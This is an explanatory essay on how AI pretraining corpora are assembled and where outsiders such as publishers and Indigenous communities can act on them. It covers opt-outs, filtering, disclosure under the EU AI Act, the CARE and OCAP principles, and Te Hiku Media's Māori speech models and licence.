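# Data sovereignty and outside control over AI pretraining data

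## How a pretraining corpus is made and where outsiders can act on it

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous quantity of text that people have written. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a developer trains the model to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in a body of text called the pretraining corpus. Developers take most of this text from the public web, usually without asking the people who wrote it. Newspapers, novelists, illustrators, website owners, Indigenous peoples and governments now want some control over this practice. Some appeal to data sovereignty, the claim that a people, a community or a state should decide how others collect and use data that comes from it or describes it. Others rely on copyright or block the programs that copy their pages.

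These outsiders do not all want the same thing. A photographer may want payment for the use of her work. A community with ceremonial knowledge that it does not share may want exclusion, with its text kept out of the corpus no matter how much money is offered. Others care less about their own text than about influence over how the finished model behaves, what it knows of their language and how it talks about them. A mechanism can deliver payment without exclusion or influence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors, for $1.5 billion. Such a payment does not change a model that has already learned from an author's book, and it gives the author no say in how the next model behaves.

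Outsiders can withhold text from a corpus or supply text to it. They can withhold it through refusal, lawsuits, licence terms or an opt-out, which is a statement that bars AI training on the content. They can supply it by agreement with a developer or by publishing it where crawlers will collect it. How much either approach achieves depends a good deal on the stage at which they act.

### From web page to corpus

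When a small Welsh-language newspaper puts a report on its website, the report's path into a model starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot. Many developers also use other people's crawls, according to *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025), an account of a 2024 meeting of technical experts, publishers and AI companies. The newspaper has its clearest power at this stage, because it can put up a paywall, block a crawler's network addresses, or ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. But the site's administrator makes that choice, and the reporter who wrote the piece and readers who commented on it may have no say.

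Many copies end up with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that keeps the largest public archive of web pages. Anyone may use the archive for free and for any purpose, including commercial use, according to *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text. Common Crawl releases the archive in periodic snapshots, called dumps. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI started from 104 dumps and 252.6 billion documents for its open model Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

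If the Welsh newspaper blocks crawlers in 2026, its pages from 2015 stay in the older dumps, and whether they are used for training depends on each developer's policy. Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot as a signal to exclude the site's *future* material. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets, but it does not say whether a new block applies to old copies.

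*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus went further by applying opt-outs retroactively. They collected websites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 and, across all their web data for 2013 to 2024, removed whatever those files blocked. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. But they checked only the million largest English domains and the million largest non-English ones, and they treated a missing file as permission. A newspaper outside those two groups would have stayed in the data even if its robots.txt file blocked crawlers. It could still ask Common Crawl and every developer to drop its domain, or sue, but for either it would first have to find out who holds a copy.

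Developers next turn the raw pages into plain text. Extraction software strips out menus and other boilerplate, where sites often put their copyright notices. *CORTEX* compares five corpora, and only its own extracts a page's metadata, so a rights statement in the page's code probably disappears from the other four.

A classifier then predicts the language of each text, and the developer decides which languages to keep. The Welsh report may be dropped at this point even though nobody objected to its use. According to *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, the team kept only pages that the classifier confidently labeled as English or Chinese. The Apertus team kept 1,811 languages. A community that wants its language in the corpus has to gather text and find developers who will take it, because opt-outs and lawsuits don't help with this.

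Quality filters remove a larger share of the text. The JoyAI team adapted models from the Chinese Qwen family to grade every document on accuracy, coherence, information density and other criteria. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the best-scoring third of pages in about 20 languages with plenty of web text, and late in training only the best tenth. In nine languages they also dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores. They left smaller languages unfiltered because the text was already scarce, so the Welsh report would have been kept. The developer sets these thresholds, but the scores depend on who labelled the examples used to train the classifier. For toxicity, the Apertus team relied largely on annotations from Pleias, a French AI company outside the project. An outsider who publishes a good set of labels can therefore affect which texts stay in a developer's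 corpus without owning any of them.

Web pages often repeat one another, and the developers of all five corpora in the *CORTEX* comparison remove duplicates. This limits what a supplier gains by posting the same text on a thousand sites, since the developer will try to keep only one copy. It does little to help someone who wants to withhold text. If another site has reprinted the Welsh report, that copy can stay in the corpus after the newspaper opts out, because a robots.txt file applies only to its own site.

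The developer still has to decide how much of each source to use in training. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, repeating some of the text they rated highest. To guide such choices, they trained small models and compared their test scores. The people who design the tests therefore influence the mix indirectly, and developers have little reason to give extra weight to text that doesn't raise scores. Developers normally choose the mix themselves. An outsider with a seat on a body that approved the mix could have more effect than a single website can by blocking crawlers.

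### From corpus to model

During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right answers more likely. Ettinger and colleagues trained their larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens. An outsider cannot intervene during the run without a court order.

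The next stage, midtraining, is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A supplier's text makes up a larger share of this smaller mix. A billion tokens would be 1% of it, compared with roughly 0.02% of the pretraining run. The last of Apertus's five pretraining stages serves much the same purpose, and the team added Wikipedia and translated proceedings of the European Parliament there. Wikipedia's volunteers and the parliament's members, probably without having considered it, have in effect supplied text for the stage where developers are most selective.

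Post-training turns the model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and scored attempts at tasks. The developer decides what counts as a good answer and often pays people to write or rate examples. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to create samples of office work for GPT-6 Astra, and it may also use ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' privacy settings. Outsiders can take such jobs, or advise on the guidelines if the developer invites them. A group that has put its text into the corpus cannot assume that the assistant will reflect it, because post-training may override the stance the model learned in pretraining. Experiments are needed to measure how much of that stance remains.

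### Why removal after training is hard

If the Welsh newspaper learns after training that its archive went into a model and wants it removed, nobody can find the articles in the weights and delete them. Each passage changed a great many weights slightly, and later passages changed the same weights again, so the effect of one article is mixed with the effect of everything else. Nottingham and Krishnan add that a finished model uses all its weights for every task, so the developer of a general-purpose model cannot honour a condition like "no military uses" for one publisher's text. The developer can leave that text out from the start, or build a separate model for each combination of conditions.

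The exact remedy is to retrain the model without the text. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, 47 of them before post-training began, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Olmo 3 is small by the standards of the leading companies, and a developer is unlikely to repeat even a run of that size for one newspaper. Collecting removal requests and applying them to the next model is much cheaper, but it leaves the current model unchanged. Some researchers work on machine unlearning, which aims to approximate the result of retraining without the expense, by adjusting a finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the text.

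The Apertus team tackled a narrower problem, word-for-word copying. Their training software used a method called the Goldfish objective, which skips a small share of the tokens (about 0.3 trillion out of 15 trillion) when adjusting the weights, so the model never trains on a passage in full. This largely prevented the model from reproducing test passages, even ones that had appeared 128 times in training. The method helps an author who fears that a chatbot will hand out her chapters, but her book has still helped to shape the model, so it has not been excluded.

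### What developers disclose

Most of these options depend on outsiders knowing what is in the corpus, and developers reveal little about it. Wan and colleagues score companies out of 100 on how open they are about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The questions changed and companies were added between the two years, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but Meta's score dropped by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. IBM scored 95, which suggests that the others could disclose more. A California law calls for a summary of training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad types of source and gives the size of the company's datasets as "trillions of tokens".

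The European Union's AI Act asks for more. Anyone who has placed a new general-purpose model on the EU market since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content on an official template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the summary must include: the large public datasets by name, the developer's crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of the domains scraped (for smaller firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine a company that publishes no summary up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outsiders had some say in what developers must report, though not in what developers train on. The Commission received more than 430 responses to its first consultation and later took comments from 111 organisations and other parties.

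Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries by 12 January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has kept count since. Its August report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls and that most had not identified the version of Common Crawl they used. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still apparently lacking one. In August the Commission used its AI Act enforcement powers for the first time, demanding information on copyright compliance as well as safety (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to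 GRIP, a trade publication, the requests went to more than 30 companies.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September 2026, is fairly typical of what the rule has produced so far. The company ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Maynard compared earlier filings and found that this band is wide enough to include both GPT-5.5 and an open model with three billion weights. Common Crawl is the only dataset OpenAI names. It lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" instead of the domain names the template calls for. On whether it has commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticks "other" rather than yes or no, and refers to "broad partnerships". The Dublin group gave the document a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave its top marks only to small open developers such as Pleias.

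The Welsh newspaper could learn from this summary that some part of Common Crawl went into GPT-6 Astra, but not which dumps to search. Even if it found its report in one of them, it could not tell whether the report had passed OpenAI's filters.

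## Indigenous data sovereignty and collective authority over data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that an Indigenous community, as a people, has authority over material such as recordings of its elders, even if it does not own the copyright. Unlike a newspaper, which usually owns the copyright in its reporters' work, a community often has no copyright in these recordings, because the rights generally belong to whoever made them, often a visiting researcher.

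The claim extends beyond recordings. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) counts as Indigenous data a people's oral histories and clan knowledge, health and census records about its members, and information about its lands, even when a government collected it. In a web crawl, that definition would cover much text that no Indigenous person wrote, such as a newspaper report on a land dispute or an ecologist's survey of caribou. Carroll and colleagues were writing mainly for research bodies, governments and museums, and their definition is harder to apply to pretraining.

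### From OCAP to CARE

In 1998 a committee overseeing a health survey of First Nations and Inuit people in Canada drew up what became the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. First Nations had long complained that outsiders studied them too much, seldom returned the results and did them little good. In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre cites as examples a study of alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska, in the 1970s and one of diabetes among the Havasupai in the 1990s.

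Ownership means that a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns her personal information. Control extends to every stage of a research project. Access means that the community can obtain data about itself wherever it is, and can decide who else can obtain it. Possession means physical control of the data. The committee's first version was OCA, and its members added possession soon afterwards. Possession matters a good deal for AI because a community can still assert ownership of a text after a crawler has copied it, but it no longer controls every copy.

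Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, affirms that Indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. In July 2015, Māori researchers attended a workshop on what the declaration implied for data. A meeting that October led to Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network. *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* (2021), from New Zealand's Tertiary Education Commission, reprints the six principles the network issued in 2018. They call for free, prior and informed consent to the use of all data from or about Māori, and for storage in New Zealand whenever possible. Māori are to decide which data are *tapu* (restricted) and which are *noa* (open).

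Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023), in *Māori Data Governance Model*, turned these ideas into a plan for New Zealand's public service. The plan has eight areas of work, including data collection, storage, reuse and classification. The posts, policies and laws that would oblige agencies to comply form what they call the authority layer, which sits above these areas. They suggest appointing a Chief Māori Data Steward, who could also set expectations for how multinational companies use Māori data.

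While OCAP is for First Nations only, the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) are for Indigenous peoples everywhere. They respond to FAIR, an influential set of principles under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Participants at a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, accepted how FAIR treats the data itself but found that it neglected the people the data is about and the purposes for which it is used. They drafted CARE to fill that gap, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published it in September 2019.

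### What CARE would require of a developer

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) sets out three sub-principles for each letter of CARE. None of the twelve deals with pretraining specifically, so applying them to a corpus takes some interpretation.

The C in the CARE principles stands for collective benefit. A developer that trained on Cree text would owe Cree communities a fair share of the value, perhaps as revenue or as cleaned text for their own language work. Paying the person who uploaded the text would not be enough, and offering the community the finished model might not be either if it writes poor Cree. Pine (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* that demonstrations in English give communities a false idea of what they will get. The statement, written with British Columbia's First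 Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, adds that, as far as its authors know, almost no AI technology can yet reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language.

Authority to control, the A in CARE, is the most demanding of the principles. It requires free, prior and informed consent from the people collectively as well as from individuals. Consent must come before the crawl, so even an opt-out system that works well is not enough. The Apertus team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, but CARE does not treat the absence of an objection as consent. A developer would also have to give the nation access to the data the developer holds and follow the nation's own protocols. Because the principle covers how data represent and identify Indigenous peoples, a nation could reasonably ask for a say in the labels and filters too.

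The R in CARE stands for responsibility, which falls on whoever works with the data. A developer would have to build a relationship with the community, help train its data workers and pay for new material in its language. It would also have to publish evidence of what it had done and who had benefited.

E, for ethics, concerns harm, justice and future use. By the alliance's standard, ethical data do not stigmatise Indigenous peoples or describe them mainly by what they lack, and the peoples themselves judge what counts as harm. This suggests that community members should help set a corpus's toxicity filters. Those filters need not remove every racist settler newspaper, since a model trained without any would learn less about what settlers did, and some communities may prefer to keep that record. The sub-principle on future use is more concrete and calls for metadata that record the data's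 origin, the purpose of collection and any limits on later use. Most of the extraction pipelines in the *CORTEX* comparison discard this metadata.

Better record-keeping would satisfy the last of these requirements and part of R, but it would not secure consent. Carroll and colleagues put the number of distinct Indigenous cultures at more than 5,000, in over 90 countries, and no developer will ask them all before starting a general crawl. The nearest practical equivalent would be for the developer to leave out any data it can identify as Indigenous and add material back by agreement.

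### One oral history under three sets of rules

Suppose that in 1968 a linguist recorded an elder telling a story that her clan tells only in winter, and typed up an English translation. The elder died in 1980. In 2014 the linguist's university put the recording and the translation in an open archive under a licence that allows any reuse, and this year a crawler copied the translation. It is fluent English prose, so it may well pass the language and quality filters.

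Copyright gives the clan very little. The linguist or his university probably owns the rights in the recording and the translation, and the university has already licensed them to everyone. The story usually falls outside copyright because generations of tellers shaped it and nobody can name an author. Any right the elder had in her own version would end 50 or 70 years after her death in most countries.

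Privacy law doesn't help either, because it generally protects identifiable living people. If the elder were alive, she might be able to object to the use of her name or voice, but her clan could not object on its own behalf. Kukutai and colleagues write that mainstream data protection deals almost entirely with individuals. *Maori Data Sovereignty* (2019), a slide deck from the Māori data movement, distinguishes a *social licence*, which rests on the participation of individuals, from a *cultural licence*, which rests on collective representation. The elder's agreement to the recording in 1968 could count towards a social licence without establishing a cultural one.

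Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the authority belongs to her people. It did not lapse when she died, and the university could not give it away by publishing the transcript. Consent to linguistic research in 1968 also does not cover training a language model. Kirikowhai Mikaere, of the Māori data organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga, similarly argued in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) that people in New Zealand have provided data but have not given permission for its use in AI.

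The clan could now ask the university to restrict the page to clan members, who may want it for teaching. A sympathetic archivist could do that in an afternoon, and later crawls would miss the page. The clan would still have its claim to the copies in older crawls, but no practical way to enforce it.

Something similar has happened with speech. Pine and the two organisations describe how Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada using recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, an audio scripture provider, apparently against the provider's terms. Meta's researchers reported that they had consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers. Meta then released the models for others to use. If the provider had agreed to the scraping, the copyright problem might have gone away, but the speakers and their communities would still have had no say.

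### Traditional Knowledge labels

The clan could also attach a Traditional Knowledge label to the archive's page. These labels are digital tags from Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous authority over heritage and data. Each community writes its own text. Some labels name the group with primary authority over an item, and others list uses the community generally approves. Local Contexts' *TK Labels* includes sacred material, gender restrictions and seasonal conditions among the things labels can flag, so the winter story would qualify. Museums and researchers can't apply labels on a community's behalf, but they can post a notice that Indigenous interests exist. According to DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels*, the notice can serve as a placeholder until the community adds a label.

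A community can apply a Traditional Knowledge label to an item it does not own, including a work in the public domain, but the label has no legal force. Mukurtu is a content management system that displays these labels, and its *Traditional knowledge labels FAQ* describes them as educational and states that they change neither copyright nor ownership. An archive could require users to agree to follow a label before granting them access, but they would then be bound by the access agreement, not the label.

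Labels also depend on someone seeing them. Mukurtu shows them in a sidebar and explains them in a pop-up when a reader hovers over the icon. Extraction software tends to strip out sidebars, so the transcript could reach the corpus without its label. A developer could solve this fairly easily by checking the page's code for label identifiers before extraction and setting labelled pages aside. The engineering body IEEE has adopted a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, which Local Contexts' *News and Resources* announced in January 2026 as the first international standard of its kind. It could give archives and developers a common format, but following it is voluntary. A page may also lack a label only because the community has never found it.

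### Local rules before global ones

*CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 statement by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, gives a community's own data rules priority over CARE. It treats CARE as the minimum standard everywhere and as a guide for communities that have no rules of their own. Under the statement, a developer therefore needs to do more than adopt CARE as company policy. The alliance lists dozens of local documents, including a research policy of the Karuk Tribe in the United States and guidelines for health research among the Sámi of northern Europe.

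So the same corpus could fall under many different rules. Copying a Māori text to a data centre in Texas would fit poorly with Te Mana Raraunga's principle on storage, while another people might care only about who hears a particular song. The alliance also wants CARE to apply to data that institutions have already collected, which for pretraining would include old web crawls.

### Who may speak for a people?

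A developer willing to ask for permission still has to know whom to ask. Carroll and colleagues treat Indigenous nations as the rights holders and distinguish them from Indigenous-run health bodies, nonprofits and businesses, which have no sovereignty. One of the ten questions for technology companies in Pine's statement is how they verify that the speakers they work with have a mandate to share what belongs to the community.

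Sometimes it is clear who has authority over a community's data. For *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit in the Canadian Arctic through the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, a partner of more than a decade, and held a licence from the Nunavut Research Institute. But neighbouring nations may share a story and disagree about it. Among Māori, both the *iwi* (tribe) and the smaller *hapū* have claims. A woman may want to publish her grandmother's stories against the wishes of her tribal council. Under Te Mana Raraunga's principles, collective rights will prevail over individual ones "in some contexts", which are not specified.

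Defenders of collective authority can fairly reply that all representation is imperfect. Governments sign treaties on behalf of citizens who oppose them, and publishers license articles against their authors' wishes. This answers the charge that collective authority is incoherent, but a developer still has to decide what to do when two legitimate bodies disagree. Leaving the text out for now seems safer, because it is easier to reverse than training on it. The granddaughter loses under this rule, and I doubt any version of collective authority can avoid such cases entirely.

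### How would a crawler recognise Indigenous data?

Institutions that hold Indigenous data often cannot find it. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that New Zealand's universities have no way to track the Māori research data in their systems and don't know how much they have. Data must be located before anyone can govern it, and locating it is harder in a web crawl, which is far larger and less orderly than a university's files.

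Software can help find Indigenous knowledge in text. Azin and colleagues ran several language-processing tools over 417 documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. One tool picked out more than 100,000 mentions of things such as communities, knowledge holders and places. An expert checked a fifth of them and accepted 94.87% of those. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team had chosen documents that were likely to contain Indigenous knowledge, and the acceptance rate does not measure how much the tool missed. At the scale of a crawl, even a small error rate would affect many documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one page in a thousand would discard about 250 million of the documents the Olmo 3 team started with. A tool that recognises a mention of an elder also cannot determine whether her clan restricts the story.

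Cruder methods may achieve more. Developers already run language classifiers, so they could set aside text in Indigenous languages until they had an agreement. They could also ask archives for lists of sensitive collections. Neither method would catch an English transcript on an obscure website, and filtering by language would also exclude text whose authors were happy to supply it.

### Does the claim conflict with open access?

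Supporters generally say that Indigenous data sovereignty is compatible with sharing data. Mikaere told RNZ that Māori data sovereignty is "not about restriction", and Kukutai and colleagues note that their model lets non-Māori use Māori data but makes the conditions explicit. Brown and colleagues add that the FAIR principles never required data to be open, only that the conditions of access be clear. Shortly before the Smithsonian Institution launched an open-access policy in 2020, for example, it issued a directive that identified sensitive content as a category requiring more care. This category included material that viewers need a certain level of knowledge to understand.

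These replies show that Indigenous authority can coexist with considerable openness. But it conflicts with the stronger view that anyone may use whatever is public for any purpose, and general web crawling relies on something close to that view. The case for restriction is strongest for ceremonial knowledge that an outsider published without permission. It is much weaker for a journalist's report on how a tribal council spends its money. The widest definitions of Indigenous data include both, and a council with a veto over such reports could use it to escape scrutiny.

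### Do principles without legal force bind anyone?

The First Nations Information Governance Centre states that no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information, and that this is a large part of why the OCAP principles exist. After researchers misrepresented the principles, the centre registered "OCAP" as a trademark. It therefore has a clearer legal remedy against someone who misuses the acronym than against someone who scrapes a First Nation's stories.

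The principles have still changed how researchers behave, because researchers depend on communities' cooperation. First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research and signed data-sharing agreements, and a scientist who ignores these may lose access, ethics approval or funding. A company running a crawler doesn't need any of the three. Azin and colleagues describe how someone extracted data from the Algonquian Dictionaries Project without authorisation. The project could demand that AI repositories delete the data, but only after it had been copied.

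Kukutai and colleagues warn that without real authority their model could become mere "voluntary guidance", and report that Māori who helped design it did not want more advisory committees. They propose a new kind of statute for Māori data, and cite the 2017 act that made the Whanganui River a legal person as proof that New Zealand's parliament can depart from familiar legal categories. Even such a statute would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad.

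In the meantime, Pine and the two organisations advise communities to publish terms of use, install protections against scraping and consider taking some or all of their language data off the public web. These measures apply the principle of possession, the P in OCAP, but taking data offline may also cut off a young person learning the language in a distant city. Communities that want to share data without giving up control can instead release it under their own terms, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media does with its licence.

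## Community licences and community-built language models

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five Māori tribes. It now has a large archive of spoken Māori, speech recognition models trained partly on that archive, and a licence that sets terms for their use. The licence gives Te Hiku considerable power over people who sign it, but none over a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere, as OpenAI did for its speech recognition model, Whisper.

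### Recording the elders

Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders who were native speakers on *Te Hāora o te Reo* (the language hour), one of the station's programmes. Staff also set up tape recorders at community meetings. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers backed a move to digital media, according to *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station's own history. About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North, so a website could reach people the radio signal did not.

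Te Hiku could have hosted its archive on a large platform, but such platforms' terms give them rights over whatever users upload. Google's terms, for example, let it make derivative works, which Te Hiku thought might include AI models that Google would sell. Te Hiku launched its own platform in 2014 instead.

Te Hiku later digitised thousands of hours of tape, but transcribing them by hand was slow. To train software to transcribe them, it needed recordings matched with exact text. Staff explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. Te Hiku then ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori, to reach younger people and learners. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.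 Contributors gave their recordings under Te Hiku's licence, on the understanding that Te Hiku would use them only for the benefit of Māori.

Several companies have offered to commercialise the data, and Te Hiku has turned them down. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explained why in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (2023). He said that the communities the data came from should decide who uses it and for what, and that Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks Māori.

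### The speech recognition model

Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of speech, using open-source software from Mozilla. It has since moved to an NVIDIA toolkit, added New Zealand English and expanded the training data to about 5,000 hours. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku has also reported 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. The model has 120 million weights, about a thirteenth as many as the largest version of Whisper. Te Hiku trains its models on eight processors in its own building.

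These scores depend on what counts as good Māori. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), examined the Māori part of FLEURS, Google's multilingual speech benchmark. It consists of translated Wikipedia sentences, apparently read by only four people, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly. The translator used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic. Te Hiku therefore made its own benchmark, Te Taumata, with 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing these older speakers, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on FLEURS would have thought the model was deteriorating.

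Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect the community's control over it, though Te Hiku does collaborate with others who work on Māori speech. But companies whose models already transcribe Māori can't use this better test without Te Hiku's help, so they may keep using the poor one.

Leoni and colleagues also describe a model that their language specialists refused to release, even though its error rate had fallen. Far North speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, but the standard spelling keeps the *wh*. The model sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech from the Kōrero Māori campaign and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the languages. This fixed the spelling and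 lowered the error rate further. A company that chose models by error rate alone would probably have released the faulty model.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence, clause by clause

Te Hiku Media has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. One of them, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the interface through which other software can use its speech tools. In the opening clause, Te Hiku offers access to those whose intentions fit Māori customs and values (*tikanga*). It also explains that it does not publish everything because most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from free tools and data, and open release would expose them to further colonisation.

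Te Hiku built its models with free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, and critics could object that it gives less away in return. Mozilla and NVIDIA chose to give their software away and lost little by it, but a small language community that published all its recordings would have much less to bargain with.

The next clause keeps guardianship of the interface with Te Hiku. According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, the terms then bar surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data and anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. The last restriction is so broad that a user would have to ask Te Hiku what it covers.

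Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its online transcription service, spells out the ban on competitors by forbidding anyone to use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this clause, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori television through Kaituhi and train a rival model on the transcripts or add them to a pretraining corpus. A company that transcribes the same programmes by hand, or with Whisper, does not breach the clause.

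The ban also applies to Māori developers. New Zealand has more than 100 tribes with their own dialects, and Te Taumata's makers say it is biased towards the Far North. A southern tribe that wanted to build a dataset with Kaituhi would need permission from an organisation that belongs to five other tribes. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities, but the licence itself provides no appeal against a refusal.

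The licence terms are more generous for users' own data. Whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian and can let Te Hiku use it to improve the tools if the customs attached to it permit. The terms differ for Rongo, a pronunciation app that processes speech on the user's phone. A user who chooses to share a recording makes Te Hiku Media the guardian of both the recording and the app's scores for it. Te Hiku may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. The Rongo licence gives no procedure for withdrawing a recording, and deleting one would not undo its effect on a model already trained.

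Te Hiku calls this a living licence and reserves the right to change it. This lets it respond to unforeseen uses, but contributors cannot be sure what the terms will be in ten years. Te Hiku also holds copyright in the wording, so other groups need its approval to adopt the licence. A New Zealand government lab got permission to use it as the default for cultural content. According to digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, staff put the licence wording or a reference to it directly into images, reports and videos so that the conditions are not accidentally lost when people copy them.

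### Sharing without a price

In December 2023 Te Hiku signed an agreement in principle with RNZ, the national public broadcaster, for access to its historical recordings. Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, the archive that holds them, then consulted tribes through an online meeting and direct discussions, a step a newspaper would not need to take when licensing its articles. Under a policy that Scoop published in 2020, the archive gives the traditional guardians of Māori recordings equal standing with copyright holders.

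RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the four conditions that the parties settled on:

- Nobody may profit financially from access to the recordings.
- RNZ supplies only material that it has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
- Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any way the parties have not agreed.
- A review will check whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and at transcribing accurately, especially names no longer in use.

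The review makes the quality of the resulting model part of the agreement, which a one-off fee would not do. RNZ also expects to benefit by using Te Hiku's interface in its own work. It had shared its archive with other media, but never for building AI tools. The first batch came from a collection the public could already hear, so RNZ took little risk.

The condition on profit may be the hardest to apply. If Te Hiku charged for a tool trained on 5,000 hours of speech, RNZ's recordings would have contributed to the income, but nobody could say exactly how much.

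### Whisper and the 1,381 hours

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. This included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than three times as much as Te Hiku had for its first model. Te Hiku's staff responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023), in *8th February 2023*, quotes their main questions: where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from that data and release it.

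OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell asked, in *Māori language governance & removal*, for a new version of Whisper trained without Māori. Another user, Sanchit Gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because it had scraped the audio from the web and kept the dataset private. Whisper labels each recording with a language before transcribing it, so he suggested that developers set the probability of the Māori label to zero. This would stop the model from producing Māori transcripts, but its weights would still contain what it had learned from Māori speakers, and anyone with another copy could leave the label on.

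Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, answered that his team wanted to know what data OpenAI had used and how the company had obtained it, and that they did not want access to the recordings. Because the dataset is private, Te Hiku cannot check whether its broadcasts are among the 1,381 hours.

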